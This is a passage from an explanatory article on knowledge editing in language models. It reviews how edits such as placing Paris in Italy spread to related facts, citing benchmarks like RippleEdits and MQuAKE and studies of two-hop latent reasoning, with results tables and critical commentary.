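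Even this may not be enough for two-step questions. A model might store "the Louvre is in France" as a separate fact, so its correct answer before the edit doesn't show that it derived the country from Paris. And a model that can give Italy's dialling code may be unable to produce it from the name of a city. Asking for the dialling code of the country Milan is in would check this, since it requires the same steps and no edit.

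### Stating the edit in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared ROME with two other methods that change the weights. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a local edit. As a baseline, they left the weights unchanged and put the edit in the prompt. For Paris, the prompt would be "Imagine that Italy would have been the country of Paris" followed by the test question.

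These are the percentages of correct answers for popular subjects, as Cohen and colleagues report them in the published version:

| Model and method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 5.7 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 100 | 100 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 6.7 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 100 | 100 | 24.3 |
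| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 21.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, ROME | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-J 6B, MEMIT | 7.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 100 | 100 | 24.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 36.4 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, prompt | 37.5 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 100 | 100 | 74.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, prompt | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 |
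| GPT-3, prompt | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 |

The perfect scores deserve little weight. There was only about one preservation question for every two edits, and on random subjects the methods that change weights scored between 10% and 31% on preservation. An alias is often a longer form of the same name, like "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, so it is an easier test than the descriptions that GPT-2 failed on in Thibodeau's work. On the other four criteria, LLaMA averages 24% with ROME and 72% with the edit in the prompt.

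Scores for relation specificity were low even though the model had answered these questions correctly before the edit and the right answers hadn't changed. ROME's design may explain why. It replaces the vector that carries what the model recalls about Paris, and the edited matrix returns nearly the same vector whether the question is about the country or the river. CounterFact couldn't reveal this because its neighbourhood questions are about other subjects.

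Logical generalisation varied most between subsets. GPT-J with ROME scored 53.8% on random subjects but only 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are more severe because more facts depend on them. Some of these questions also test the edited fact in reverse. For example, if Nicholas is now Prince's brother, then Prince must also be Nicholas's brother. Models have trouble recalling stored facts in reverse even without an edit.

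With the edit in the prompt, LLaMA answered 85% of the Compositionality I questions correctly. For the Paris edit, this would mean that the model reads "Italy", finds the dialling code in its own weights and gives +39. So the model has the facts about the new object and can combine them with something it has just read. A general inability to combine facts therefore can't explain why it answered only 37% correctly after a ROME edit. Either ROME writes the new fact in a form that later layers can't use in the normal way, or stored facts are harder to combine than facts in a prompt.

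The prompt method needs a model that answers as if the supposition were true. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, at most 20% of the edits were testable this way, and Cohen and colleagues left those models out. GPT-3 gave non-answers such as "unknown" to 49 of 100 sampled logical generalisation questions, compared with 28 for LLaMA.

Comparisons between methods also need some caution, because a method's score covers only the edits that worked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the benchmark to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and its scores cover between 18 and 99 edits out of 100, depending on the model and method. In the 2023 results on popular subjects, the number of usable edits varied less, from about 670 to 830 out of 1,000, so a gap of 48 points probably isn't explained by methods being scored on different edits.

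### What the wrong answers were

If the model stored each fact separately and the edit changed only one, its wrong answers should be the ones it gave before the edit. Cohen and colleagues checked this by sorting 200 failures for each of several models and editing methods. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in 20.5% of the failures, declined to answer in 45%, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. On GPT-2 XL, it gave its old answer in 27%.

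So in most failures after ROME, the edit had changed the model's answer without correcting it, whereas an untouched entry in a lookup table would have returned the old answer. This weakens RippleEdits as evidence that knowledge is disconnected, though the sample probably understates the share of old answers among the failures. It seems to include relation specificity questions, where the old answer is correct and so never counts as a failure.

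*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found similar damage over a longer range. It tracks answers up to five steps away from an updated fact, and some still changed from right to wrong at that distance. The errors persisted further in larger models, and the smallest instruction-tuned model resisted them best. Changes five steps away are therefore a sign of a well-connected model only if they are correct.

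### Overlapping gradients

Some related answers do change correctly. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict which ones from the model's weights before the edit. For each fact they computed a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small increase in each weight would affect the probability of the answer. If two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, their gradients point in similar directions. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between them:

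GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here x is the fact to edit, y is a related fact, and q and a are the question and original answer for each. A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions.

A short calculation shows why this might predict propagation. Write gₓ and g_y for the two gradients. Suppose we make "France" less probable as the country of Paris by moving the weights a small step ε against gₓ. The probability of "France" as the country of the Louvre then changes by approximately

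−ε (gₓ · g_y)

This change is a decrease if the gradients overlap and close to zero if they are at right angles, whether or not the facts are logically related. The approximation holds only for small steps, and ROME doesn't follow the gradient of the whole model, so the measure needs testing on real edits.

Qin and colleagues tested it on RippleEdits with three measures of success. Absolute gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct new answer to the related question. Relative gain divides this by the rise for the edited fact itself. Exact match is the share of 50 sampled answers that contain the correct one. The table shows the Pearson correlation of each with GradSim:

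| Model, method and subset | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, ROME, popular | 0.796 | 0.848 | 0.805 |
| LLaMA 7B, MEMIT, popular | 0.771 | 0.113 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, popular | 0.628 | 0.011 | 0.819 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME, recent | 0.497 | 0.099 | 0.628 |

These correlations are fairly strong, except those for relative gain. The rank correlations for relative gain are between 0.46 and 0.81, so a few extreme ratios probably distorted its other figures. Such ratios occur when an edit barely changes its own target. A bigger worry is that the results fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two separate clusters can produce a high correlation even when GradSim predicts little within either one. Qin and colleagues also say they have not shown that gradient overlap causes propagation.

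Their most useful evidence comes from cases where overlap and logic disagree. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, and whatever raised the probability of one answer raised the other almost as much. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when the question was about DiCaprio's language. "Syria" had a higher GradSim with the edit than the expected "Arabic" did. (A new passport wouldn't really change his language, but "Syria" is wrong in any case.)

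Overlap can also differ between two consequences of the same edit. In an example on Qin and colleagues' conference poster, the edit makes the actor Jet Li a citizen of Singapore. The edited model correctly gives the Singapore dollar as his country's currency, but still gives Chinese as its main language, where the expected answer was English. GradSim was higher for the currency. Both questions depend on the edit in the same way, so a model that looked up Li's country and then a fact about that country should get both right or both wrong, provided it knew both facts about Singapore.

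Overlap between activations matters as well as overlap between gradients. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's activations for two facts at the last token of each subject, in one middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, the cosine between these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with how much an edit to one fact disturbed the other. For GradSim, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.69 on the same pairs. This is roughly what ROME's formula predicts, since all five methods belong to the same family as ROME, in which an edit's effect on another subject depends on how similar the two subjects' keys are.

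Baser and colleagues measured any change in an answer, whether or not it was correct, and their test pairs included facts from unrelated fields. An edit to a political fact could alter an answer about music. A similar effect may explain the strange arrows in the belief graphs, although those models were much smaller and the researchers edited them by ordinary training.

### How neighbouring facts help and hinder

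The same overlap that carries an edit to the right places can carry it to the wrong ones. In June 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), measured both for each edit:

positive ripple rate = facts that took the correct new answer / facts that should change

negative ripple rate = facts that went from right to wrong / facts that should stay

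On GPT-J, five editing methods averaged 62.5% on the first measure and 64.7% on the second. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts its changes to directions that don't affect a sample of stored facts, did better than ROME at propagation (66.8% against 60.5%) but damaged more of the facts that should have stayed (71.2% against 65.9%). Huang and colleagues built their own lists of neighbouring facts, so these rates aren't comparable with the RippleEdits scores above.

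They then divided the edits into three equal groups according to each of three properties of the neighbouring facts, all measured before the edit:

- **Key similarity** is the cosine between the key of the edited fact and the key of a neighbour. Propagation was best at moderate similarity and could fall when similarity was high. Damage to facts that should stay rose steadily with similarity.
- **Gradient similarity** is much like GradSim but uses only the weights of the edited layer. For most methods, higher similarity went with better propagation, and it had a weaker link with damage.
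- **Density** measures how tightly the keys of the facts that should stay cluster together. Edits in dense clusters did more damage, without a comparable gain in propagation.

The fall at high key similarity seems odd, since it should be easier to reach a close neighbour. But facts that change together often need different answers. After the Paris edit, one question needs "Italy" and another needs "+39". Let Ŵ be the edited matrix, as in ROME, and suppose it has to return the value v₁ for key k₁ and v₂ for key k₂. Then v₁ − v₂ = Ŵ(k₁ − k₂), which gives

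‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ‖ ‖k₁ − k₂‖

where ‖Ŵ‖ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If the keys are almost identical and the values far apart, ‖Ŵ‖ has to be large, and a matrix that stretches small differences so much is likely to disturb other facts. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole group of neighbours. The pattern in their data is only a correlation, because they compared edits that happened to have different neighbours and did not vary the neighbours themselves.

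One way to avoid the problem is to edit related facts too. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find facts that follow from an edit and changes them together, which improved logical generalisation by more than 30% over earlier methods. Huang and colleagues also choose the new values for a group of facts jointly, and reject an edit if those values don't produce the right answers. On LLaMA 3 8B, their method scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 53.8% and 36.1% for ROME.

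This is progress for updating models, but it makes RippleEdits less useful as a test of connected knowledge. Every method in that comparison, including ROME, received the neighbouring facts as further edits. If a researcher has separately written "the Louvre is in Italy" into the weights, the model can give that answer without linking the Louvre to Paris.

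## Chaining an altered or newly learned fact with others

Suppose a researcher has edited a model to place Paris in Italy and asks it for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands. The right answer is now Rome, and the model needs three facts to reach it:

1. (Louvre, city, Paris), which it learned in training
2. (Paris, country, Italy), which the researcher has just written into its weights
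3. (Italy, capital, Rome), which it also learned in training

A model taught that Paris is in Italy might be asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre is. It was never taught to answer "Rome" to a question about the Louvre, so it has to chain the new fact with two old ones. It might write "The Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in Italy, and the capital of Italy is Rome." Or it might answer "Rome" immediately, doing all the chaining inside the network. Many models can chain the facts when they write out the steps but not when they answer immediately.

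### Recalling an edit without using it

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a benchmark of such questions. They took chains of two to four triples about well-known people, places and things from Wikidata, and dropped every chain with a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall. Then they changed one or more facts in each chain. One chain links the film character WALL-E to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. One edit changes the creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and a second edit moves the university to Beijing. After both edits, the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator is in Beijing.

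They kept a case only if its final answer changed, which rules out questions like the one about the euro. An OpenAI model wrote three versions of each question, and a case counts as correct if the edited model gets any of the three right. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact recalled | Multi-hop, at once | Multi-hop, with chain of thought |
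|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Finetuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After being edited with ROME, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases, but it answered the multi-hop question correctly in only 7.4%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that editing methods like this hard-code a new fact instead of making it part of what the model knows.

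The unedited model is an imperfect baseline. It could recall every fact in every chain but still failed on most of the questions. It probably got some of the others right without chaining, because people often write online that the Louvre is in France, whereas nobody writes that it is in Italy. The drop from 40.5% to 7.4% therefore reflects both the harm done by the edit and the loss of answers that the model had stored whole. A fairer baseline would use true chains that people rarely write down, such as the capital of the country where some minor museum in Milan stands.

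Chain of thought also helped less than one would expect, given that each written step is a question about a single fact and the edited models were good at those. But writing out the steps didn't help GPT-J before the edits either, so GPT-J is a poor model for testing what written reasoning can do.

A chain of thought did help on a second set of questions, about real changes such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. The unedited model scored 34.3% when answering directly and 46.8% with a chain of thought. After a MEND edit, it scored 16.0% and 38.2%, so writing out the reasoning made up for most of the damage. After a ROME edit, the scores were only 0.3% and 11.3%, even though the model produced the edited fact every time on these questions.

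Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, a system that leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in a searchable list. The model writes a subquestion, answers it from its weights, and then checks the answer against the closest edit on the list. For the Louvre, it would write a subquestion about which country Paris is in, answer France, find the edit and switch to Italy. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the invented cases and 85.9% of the real changes. The weights still place Paris in France, so the new fact is combined with others only in the text.

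Written reasoning can also bypass an edit. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this edit skipping. After an edit that changes which country Paris is in, a model asked about the Louvre may write "The Louvre is in France. The capital of France is Paris." Neither sentence depends on the edited fact, so the edit has no effect. In the paper's own example, an edit changes the US president, but the model generates a sub-question about who the First Lady is and answers it from memory.

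Liu and colleagues also tested weight edits on LLaMA 3 8B. After ROME, the model answered 15.3% of cases correctly with a chain of thought, but it followed the expected chain of facts in only 6.5%. They treat skipping as a fault in how the model breaks up the question, and they get 65.3% by looking up the relevant edit first and using it to guide the breakdown. But the fact that the model can skip at all is what matters for whether its knowledge is connected, because a model that always worked out the Louvre's country from the country of Paris would have no separate "the Louvre is in France" to fall back on.

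### A fact that arrives too late

When a model has to answer in a single pass, the order of its layers can keep it from combining facts. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. To get from Paris to Rome, the model has to recall "Italy" in one layer and look up Italy's capital in a later one. Suppose the weights that link Italy to Rome are in layer 8, but the edit adds "Italy" in layer 20. Layer 8 has already run by then, so its weights can't use "Italy" to look up Rome. Researchers call this "hopping too late".

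If each fact were in one randomly chosen layer, two facts would be in the right order half the time. Three facts have six possible orders, only one of which works, so the model would answer the Louvre question correctly one time in six. Models may hold copies of a fact in several layers, which improves the odds. A chain of thought removes the problem because once the model has written "Italy", the word goes back in at the first layer and the model can use every layer again.

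He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used ROME to write the same kind of edit at different depths and then asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The edited fact can come first or second in such a question:

- **First hop:** What is the capital of the country Paris is in? The model needs "Italy" early, so that a later layer can turn it into "Rome".
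- **Second hop:** Which country is the city with the Louvre in? The model first has to get from the Louvre to Paris, so the edit should work better in a late layer.

In the table, "recall" is the percentage of correct answers when He and colleagues asked for the edited fact alone, in new wording.

| Edited layer | First hop: recall | First hop: two-hop question | Second hop: recall | Second hop: two-hop question |
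|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

The pattern is the predicted one. Part of the fall in the first-hop scores has nothing to do with order, because edits in late layers also stop working when the wording changes. Dividing each two-hop score by the recall next to it gives a rough correction. The first-hop figure then falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20, while the second-hop figure rises from 5% to 36%. I find the second-hop result the more convincing one

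, because accuracy went up even while recall of the edited fact fell by almost two thirds.

Even the best second-hop score is only 10%, probably because the question about the Louvre doesn't contain the word "Paris". The edit takes effect only if the model's own recollection that the Louvre is in Paris produces a similar key, and ROME doesn't ensure this. Keys also vary with the wording of the prompt. He et al. compared the keys for the same subject in two wordings, and the cosine between them fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

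Their remedy is to write the same edit into several layers. With copies in six layers, accuracy on second-hop questions reached 39.8%. This may have little to do with chaining, because the right answer to a second-hop question is the edited object itself, so a model that outputs "Italy" for every question about a French place will score well. The edited model seems to behave this way, since its CounterFact score for neighbouring subjects dropped from 76.3 to 17.0. Accuracy on first-hop questions, where the right answer is "Rome" rather than "Italy", was slightly lower than with a single edit at layer 5 (23.3% against 28.3%).

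A single edit can also be too strong. If a model has been edited to place Paris in Italy and is asked for the capital of the country Paris is in, it may stop halfway and answer "Italy" instead of "Rome". He and colleagues looked at the first-hop questions that the model would have answered correctly if the halfway answer had been barred. After an edit at layer 5, the model gave the halfway answer to 30% of these questions, compared with 3% before editing.

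A model probably doesn't move along the chain strictly one fact at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined unedited GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. They copied the vector from one position and layer into a different prompt and had the model write out what the vector stood for. If the models worked step by step, the intermediate facts should become readable in earlier layers than the final answer.

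On two-hop questions, the intermediate fact became readable before the final answer. But on four-hop questions, the final answer first became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate fact only at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related things at once, including a possible answer, and that later layers select among them. Readings from such early layers are noisy, though this result held after their filtering. If they are right, a model may have given the correct capital for the Louvre before the edit without going through Paris, so an edit to Paris would not necessarily change its answer.

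### New facts from ordinary training

Perhaps these failures are due more to editing than to the models themselves. ROME writes a new answer into one matrix and leaves the old answer in place, which is not how models normally learn facts.

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, used a one-sentence definition of each thing to teach small models about things newer than their training data. A model that has learned that *Dracula* is a television horror drama should complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared". This is also a short chain, since the model has to combine the new fact with what it knows about horror.

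On 170 multiple-choice questions of this kind, GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, scored 34.1% before finetuning and 57.7% after it. It scored 60.0% with the definition in the prompt and no finetuning. Finetuning seems to work almost as well as putting the definition in the prompt, but more than half of the right answers appear word for word in the definitions.

The gap between finetuning on a definition and putting it in the prompt is clearer on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, whose missing words rarely appear in the definition. Onoe and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Finetuning lowered it only from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. On a subset of sentences whose missing words do appear in the definition, finetuning lowered it from 21.1 to 12.1. Training on a definition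 mostly taught the models to repeat its words, although one sentence is very little to learn from.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Russ corresponds to the Louvre here, Hay to Paris and Showing to Italy. They phrased each question in 30 ways and never put the two facts in a pair in the same document.

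For 450 of the pairs, the models also trained on the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", both with written steps and with an immediate answer, which gave them ample opportunity to learn to chain facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models trained only on the single facts and were then tested on the two-hop questions. Because the people and cities were invented, no model could have memorised the answers.

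Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check how much probability the model gave to the right city. Throughout training, it was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers, so these two models weren't narrowly missing the right answer.

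The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation, because if the facts were placed at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order and should have worked. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally as it read "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

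They hypothesize that the model learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles, as an output when the question is about Russ and as an input when the question is about Hay's birthplace. Wang and Sun gave much the same explanation for the reversal curse. In a chain of thought, the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as input, so the missing connection does no harm.

### Facts that connect only in writing

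A model can fail here in two ways. Suppose it now places Paris in Italy. If it still writes that the Louvre is in France, the facts are not connected. Suppose instead that it is asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre is. If it reaches "Rome" by reasoning in writing but says "Paris" when it has to answer immediately, the facts are connected only through written reasoning. The finetuned models failed in this second way with Russ and Hay.

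Writing out intermediate steps is a useful way for a model to connect facts, but it works even if the facts are stored separately. A lookup table could do the same if it wrote down each result and used it in the next lookup. It would look up the Louvre's city and find Paris, look up Paris's country and find the altered entry, Italy, and then look up Italy's capital. The model has to ask the right questions in the right order, which depends more on its skill in reasoning than on what it knows about Paris.

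Balesni and colleagues found two situations in which models could chain new facts without writing out the intermediate step. In one, both facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence that the facts are connected, because a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing also trains the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". The model may have learned that link as a third, separate fact. When the researchers put facts about ten other pairs between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the right answer remained somewhat more probable than a random one.

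In the other situation, only the first fact is new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala. The model already knew who created Scala, and it could name the creator of her favourite language without first writing out any reasoning. Across 17 sets of such facts, it was right about 20% of the time. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it correctly answered roughly three in ten of the questions it could have answered. It could not have learned a direct link between an invented person and Scala's creator, so it must have chained the two facts internally.

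Balesni and colleagues leave open why this works when combining two new facts fails. They point out that a general difference between finetuned and pretrained facts wouldn't explain it, because here the model combined one of each. One possibility is that Scala appears in many facts, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the object, so pretraining has already linked its two roles. "Hay" appeared in only a couple of facts. Paris and Italy are more like Scala in this respect, which gives some reason to expect the Louvre chain to work.

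But the order of the facts matters here too. In this experiment the new fact always came first, as it does in "What is the capital of the country Paris is in?" He et al. got a similar score for that order, 28.3%, with a ROME edit at layer 5. When the question is which country the Louvre is in, the new fact about Paris comes second, and they got between 4% and 10% with single edits. Balesni et al. conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining, but they tested only the easier order.

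### Chaining at once in larger models

A model may also fail because it can't yet chain any facts in a single pass, even if it has stored them well. Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this in part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* with facts that are all in the prompt, so the model has nothing to recall. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, links each of three more people to someone in the first group with the same birth year, and asks when a person in the second group was born. Guessing among the three years would give 33.3% accuracy.

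Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one or two trillion tokens. When the prompt stated a birth year directly and contained no extra text, every model could repeat the year at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop question, nearly all scored close to chance. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

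GPT-J has only 6 billion weights, so its failures on MQuAKE may tell us little about how it stores facts. The result also suggests another reading of one RippleEdits score. LLaMA 7B correctly answered 85% of one type of two-step question when the edit was in the prompt, but that prompt named only one new object. The model could go straight from "Italy" to the dialling code without working out which country the question meant. Allen-Zhu's prompts contain three years, and the model must follow the link to pick the right one.

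These were base models with fairly little training by current standards. Frontier models do much better, even when they have to recall the facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The facts in each chain are so unrelated that a model is unlikely to have seen the answer, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the questions right when it was allowed to reason. The table shows the percentage correct when models had to answer immediately. "Filler" means the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question.

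| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered at most 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

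Filler helps even though counting to 300 contains no information about Tesla. It doesn't make the network deeper, since information still has to pass up through the same layers, but it gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel. The size of the improvement suggests that late hops aren't the only limit on these models.

Another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows that the number of sequential steps still matters. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, which it can look up in parallel. It was right 7.3% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, which it can do only after adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

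The Louvre question has three hops, so these figures suggest that the best model of early 2026 would often have missed it without writing anything down. Chains of better-known facts may be easier. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt chose more familiar two-hop questions, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. All these questions use facts that the models learned in pretraining, and it is still unknown whether models could chain a newly learned fact, such as Paris being in Italy, as easily.

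## Small artificial worlds where the right answer is known

Nobody can list everything that would follow if Paris were in Italy, because the claim leaves open how this came about. The border may have moved, or the records may have been wrong and Paris was Italian all along. Or a town in Piedmont may have taken the name Paris and the old Paris been given a new one. In that last case, a model that still places the Louvre in France after the edit would be right, but it would fail the usual tests.

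Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution. In one of their examples, someone learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to ours, but it often isn't clear which world that is. An edit also lacks the source and supporting evidence that people use to decide which other beliefs to change.

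*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap in terms of logic. Before working out what an edit implies, someone has to choose which old beliefs to hold fixed, a set the paper calls the deduction anchor. If the set is empty, "Paris is in Italy" implies nothing about the Louvre. If the set instead contains every old belief that doesn't contradict the edit by itself, it includes both "the Louvre is in Paris" and "the Louvre is in France", which can't both be true once Paris is in Italy. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so this choice doesn't settle the consequences either.

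Liu and colleagues also told models that one city was near a city in another country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of their answers, which seems reasonable. In a separate test, the researchers replaced bare facts with descriptions of events that would make those facts true, and LLaMA 2 7B Chat generally became more certain of its answers to related questions. This doesn't show that its answers became more accurate, and the longer descriptions may have contained more of the answers.

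### Bayes' rule for a city and its country

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world with known rules so that they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would respond to each edit. Their ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a probability.

Take a city that a reasoner knows little about. The reasoner gives it an 80% chance of being in France and a 20% chance of being in Italy. An atlas that picks the right one of these two countries nine times out of ten places the city in Italy. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the chance of this atlas entry if the city really were in that country:

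France: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Italy: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Dividing each number by their total, 0.26, gives 31% for France and 69% for Italy. If a second, independent atlas of the same quality agrees with the first, the probability of Italy rises to 95%.

The reasoner's other beliefs about the city should change too. Suppose that 90% of cities in France and 10% of cities in Italy are mainly French-speaking, and that the reasoner knows nothing else about this city's language. Then

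P(French-speaking) = P(France) × 0.9 + P(Italy) × 0.1

The probability for the language is 74% before the reasoner consults the atlases and 14% afterwards. A reasoner who concluded that the city was in Italy but left the language at 74% would have changed one belief and ignored its consequences. This standard also specifies how much the probability of an uncertain consequence should change, whereas the RippleEdits criteria only mark each consequence right or wrong.

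### Editing someone's university

Hase and colleagues took ten relations from Wikidata and paired them so that one relation in each pair depends on the other. In their artificial world, a person's place of study affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. For each subject and relation, they generated ten sentences, at least six with the correct answer and the rest with other answers. They added sentences that call a statement true or false, or that contain "and", "or" or "not". The corpus covers 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens.

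Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this corpus until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts. The ideal reasoner learns from the same corpus by counting. It starts each possible answer with a count of one, adds one for each sentence that gives that answer, and divides by the total to get a probability. It treats an edit as extra sentences that give the new answer, enough to raise that answer's probability to at least 95%. To edit the transformer, they finetuned it with rank-one changes to its MLP matrices, a method very close to ROME.

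One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. The ideal reasoner's most likely occupation for her then changed from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", with a probability of 27%. The transformer learned the new university, but its answer about her occupation did not change to match.

The table shows results for all edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question. "Error" is the average gap between the transformer's probability and the ideal reasoner's.

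| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits almost never produced the right answer to the dependent question. On average, the transformer's probability was 59 percentage points away from where it should have been. This error doesn't show how far the edits moved the probabilities, and the wrong answers alone don't show whether the transformer kept its old answers or switched to other wrong ones.

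The edits didn't even carry over to another way of stating the same fact. After the edit about Coates, the transformer completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, but did not judge the full sentence to be true. The probability it gives the completion should equal the probability it gives the sentence being true. Across all edits, the average gap between the two grew from 0.40 to 0.52. The gap of 0.40 before editing means that the transformer had never properly learned what "true" meant, so the editing method explains only part of the failure.

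The 1% is open to a similar doubt. The corpus contained ten sentences about Coates's occupation, so the transformer could memorise it without learning any link between universities and occupations. The ideal reasoner ignores what those sentences say about Coates and uses them only to learn what graduates of each university tend to do. This is correct in a world where the university alone sets the odds, but someone who learned that a well-known film producer had studied at a different university wouldn't conclude that she was probably a politician.

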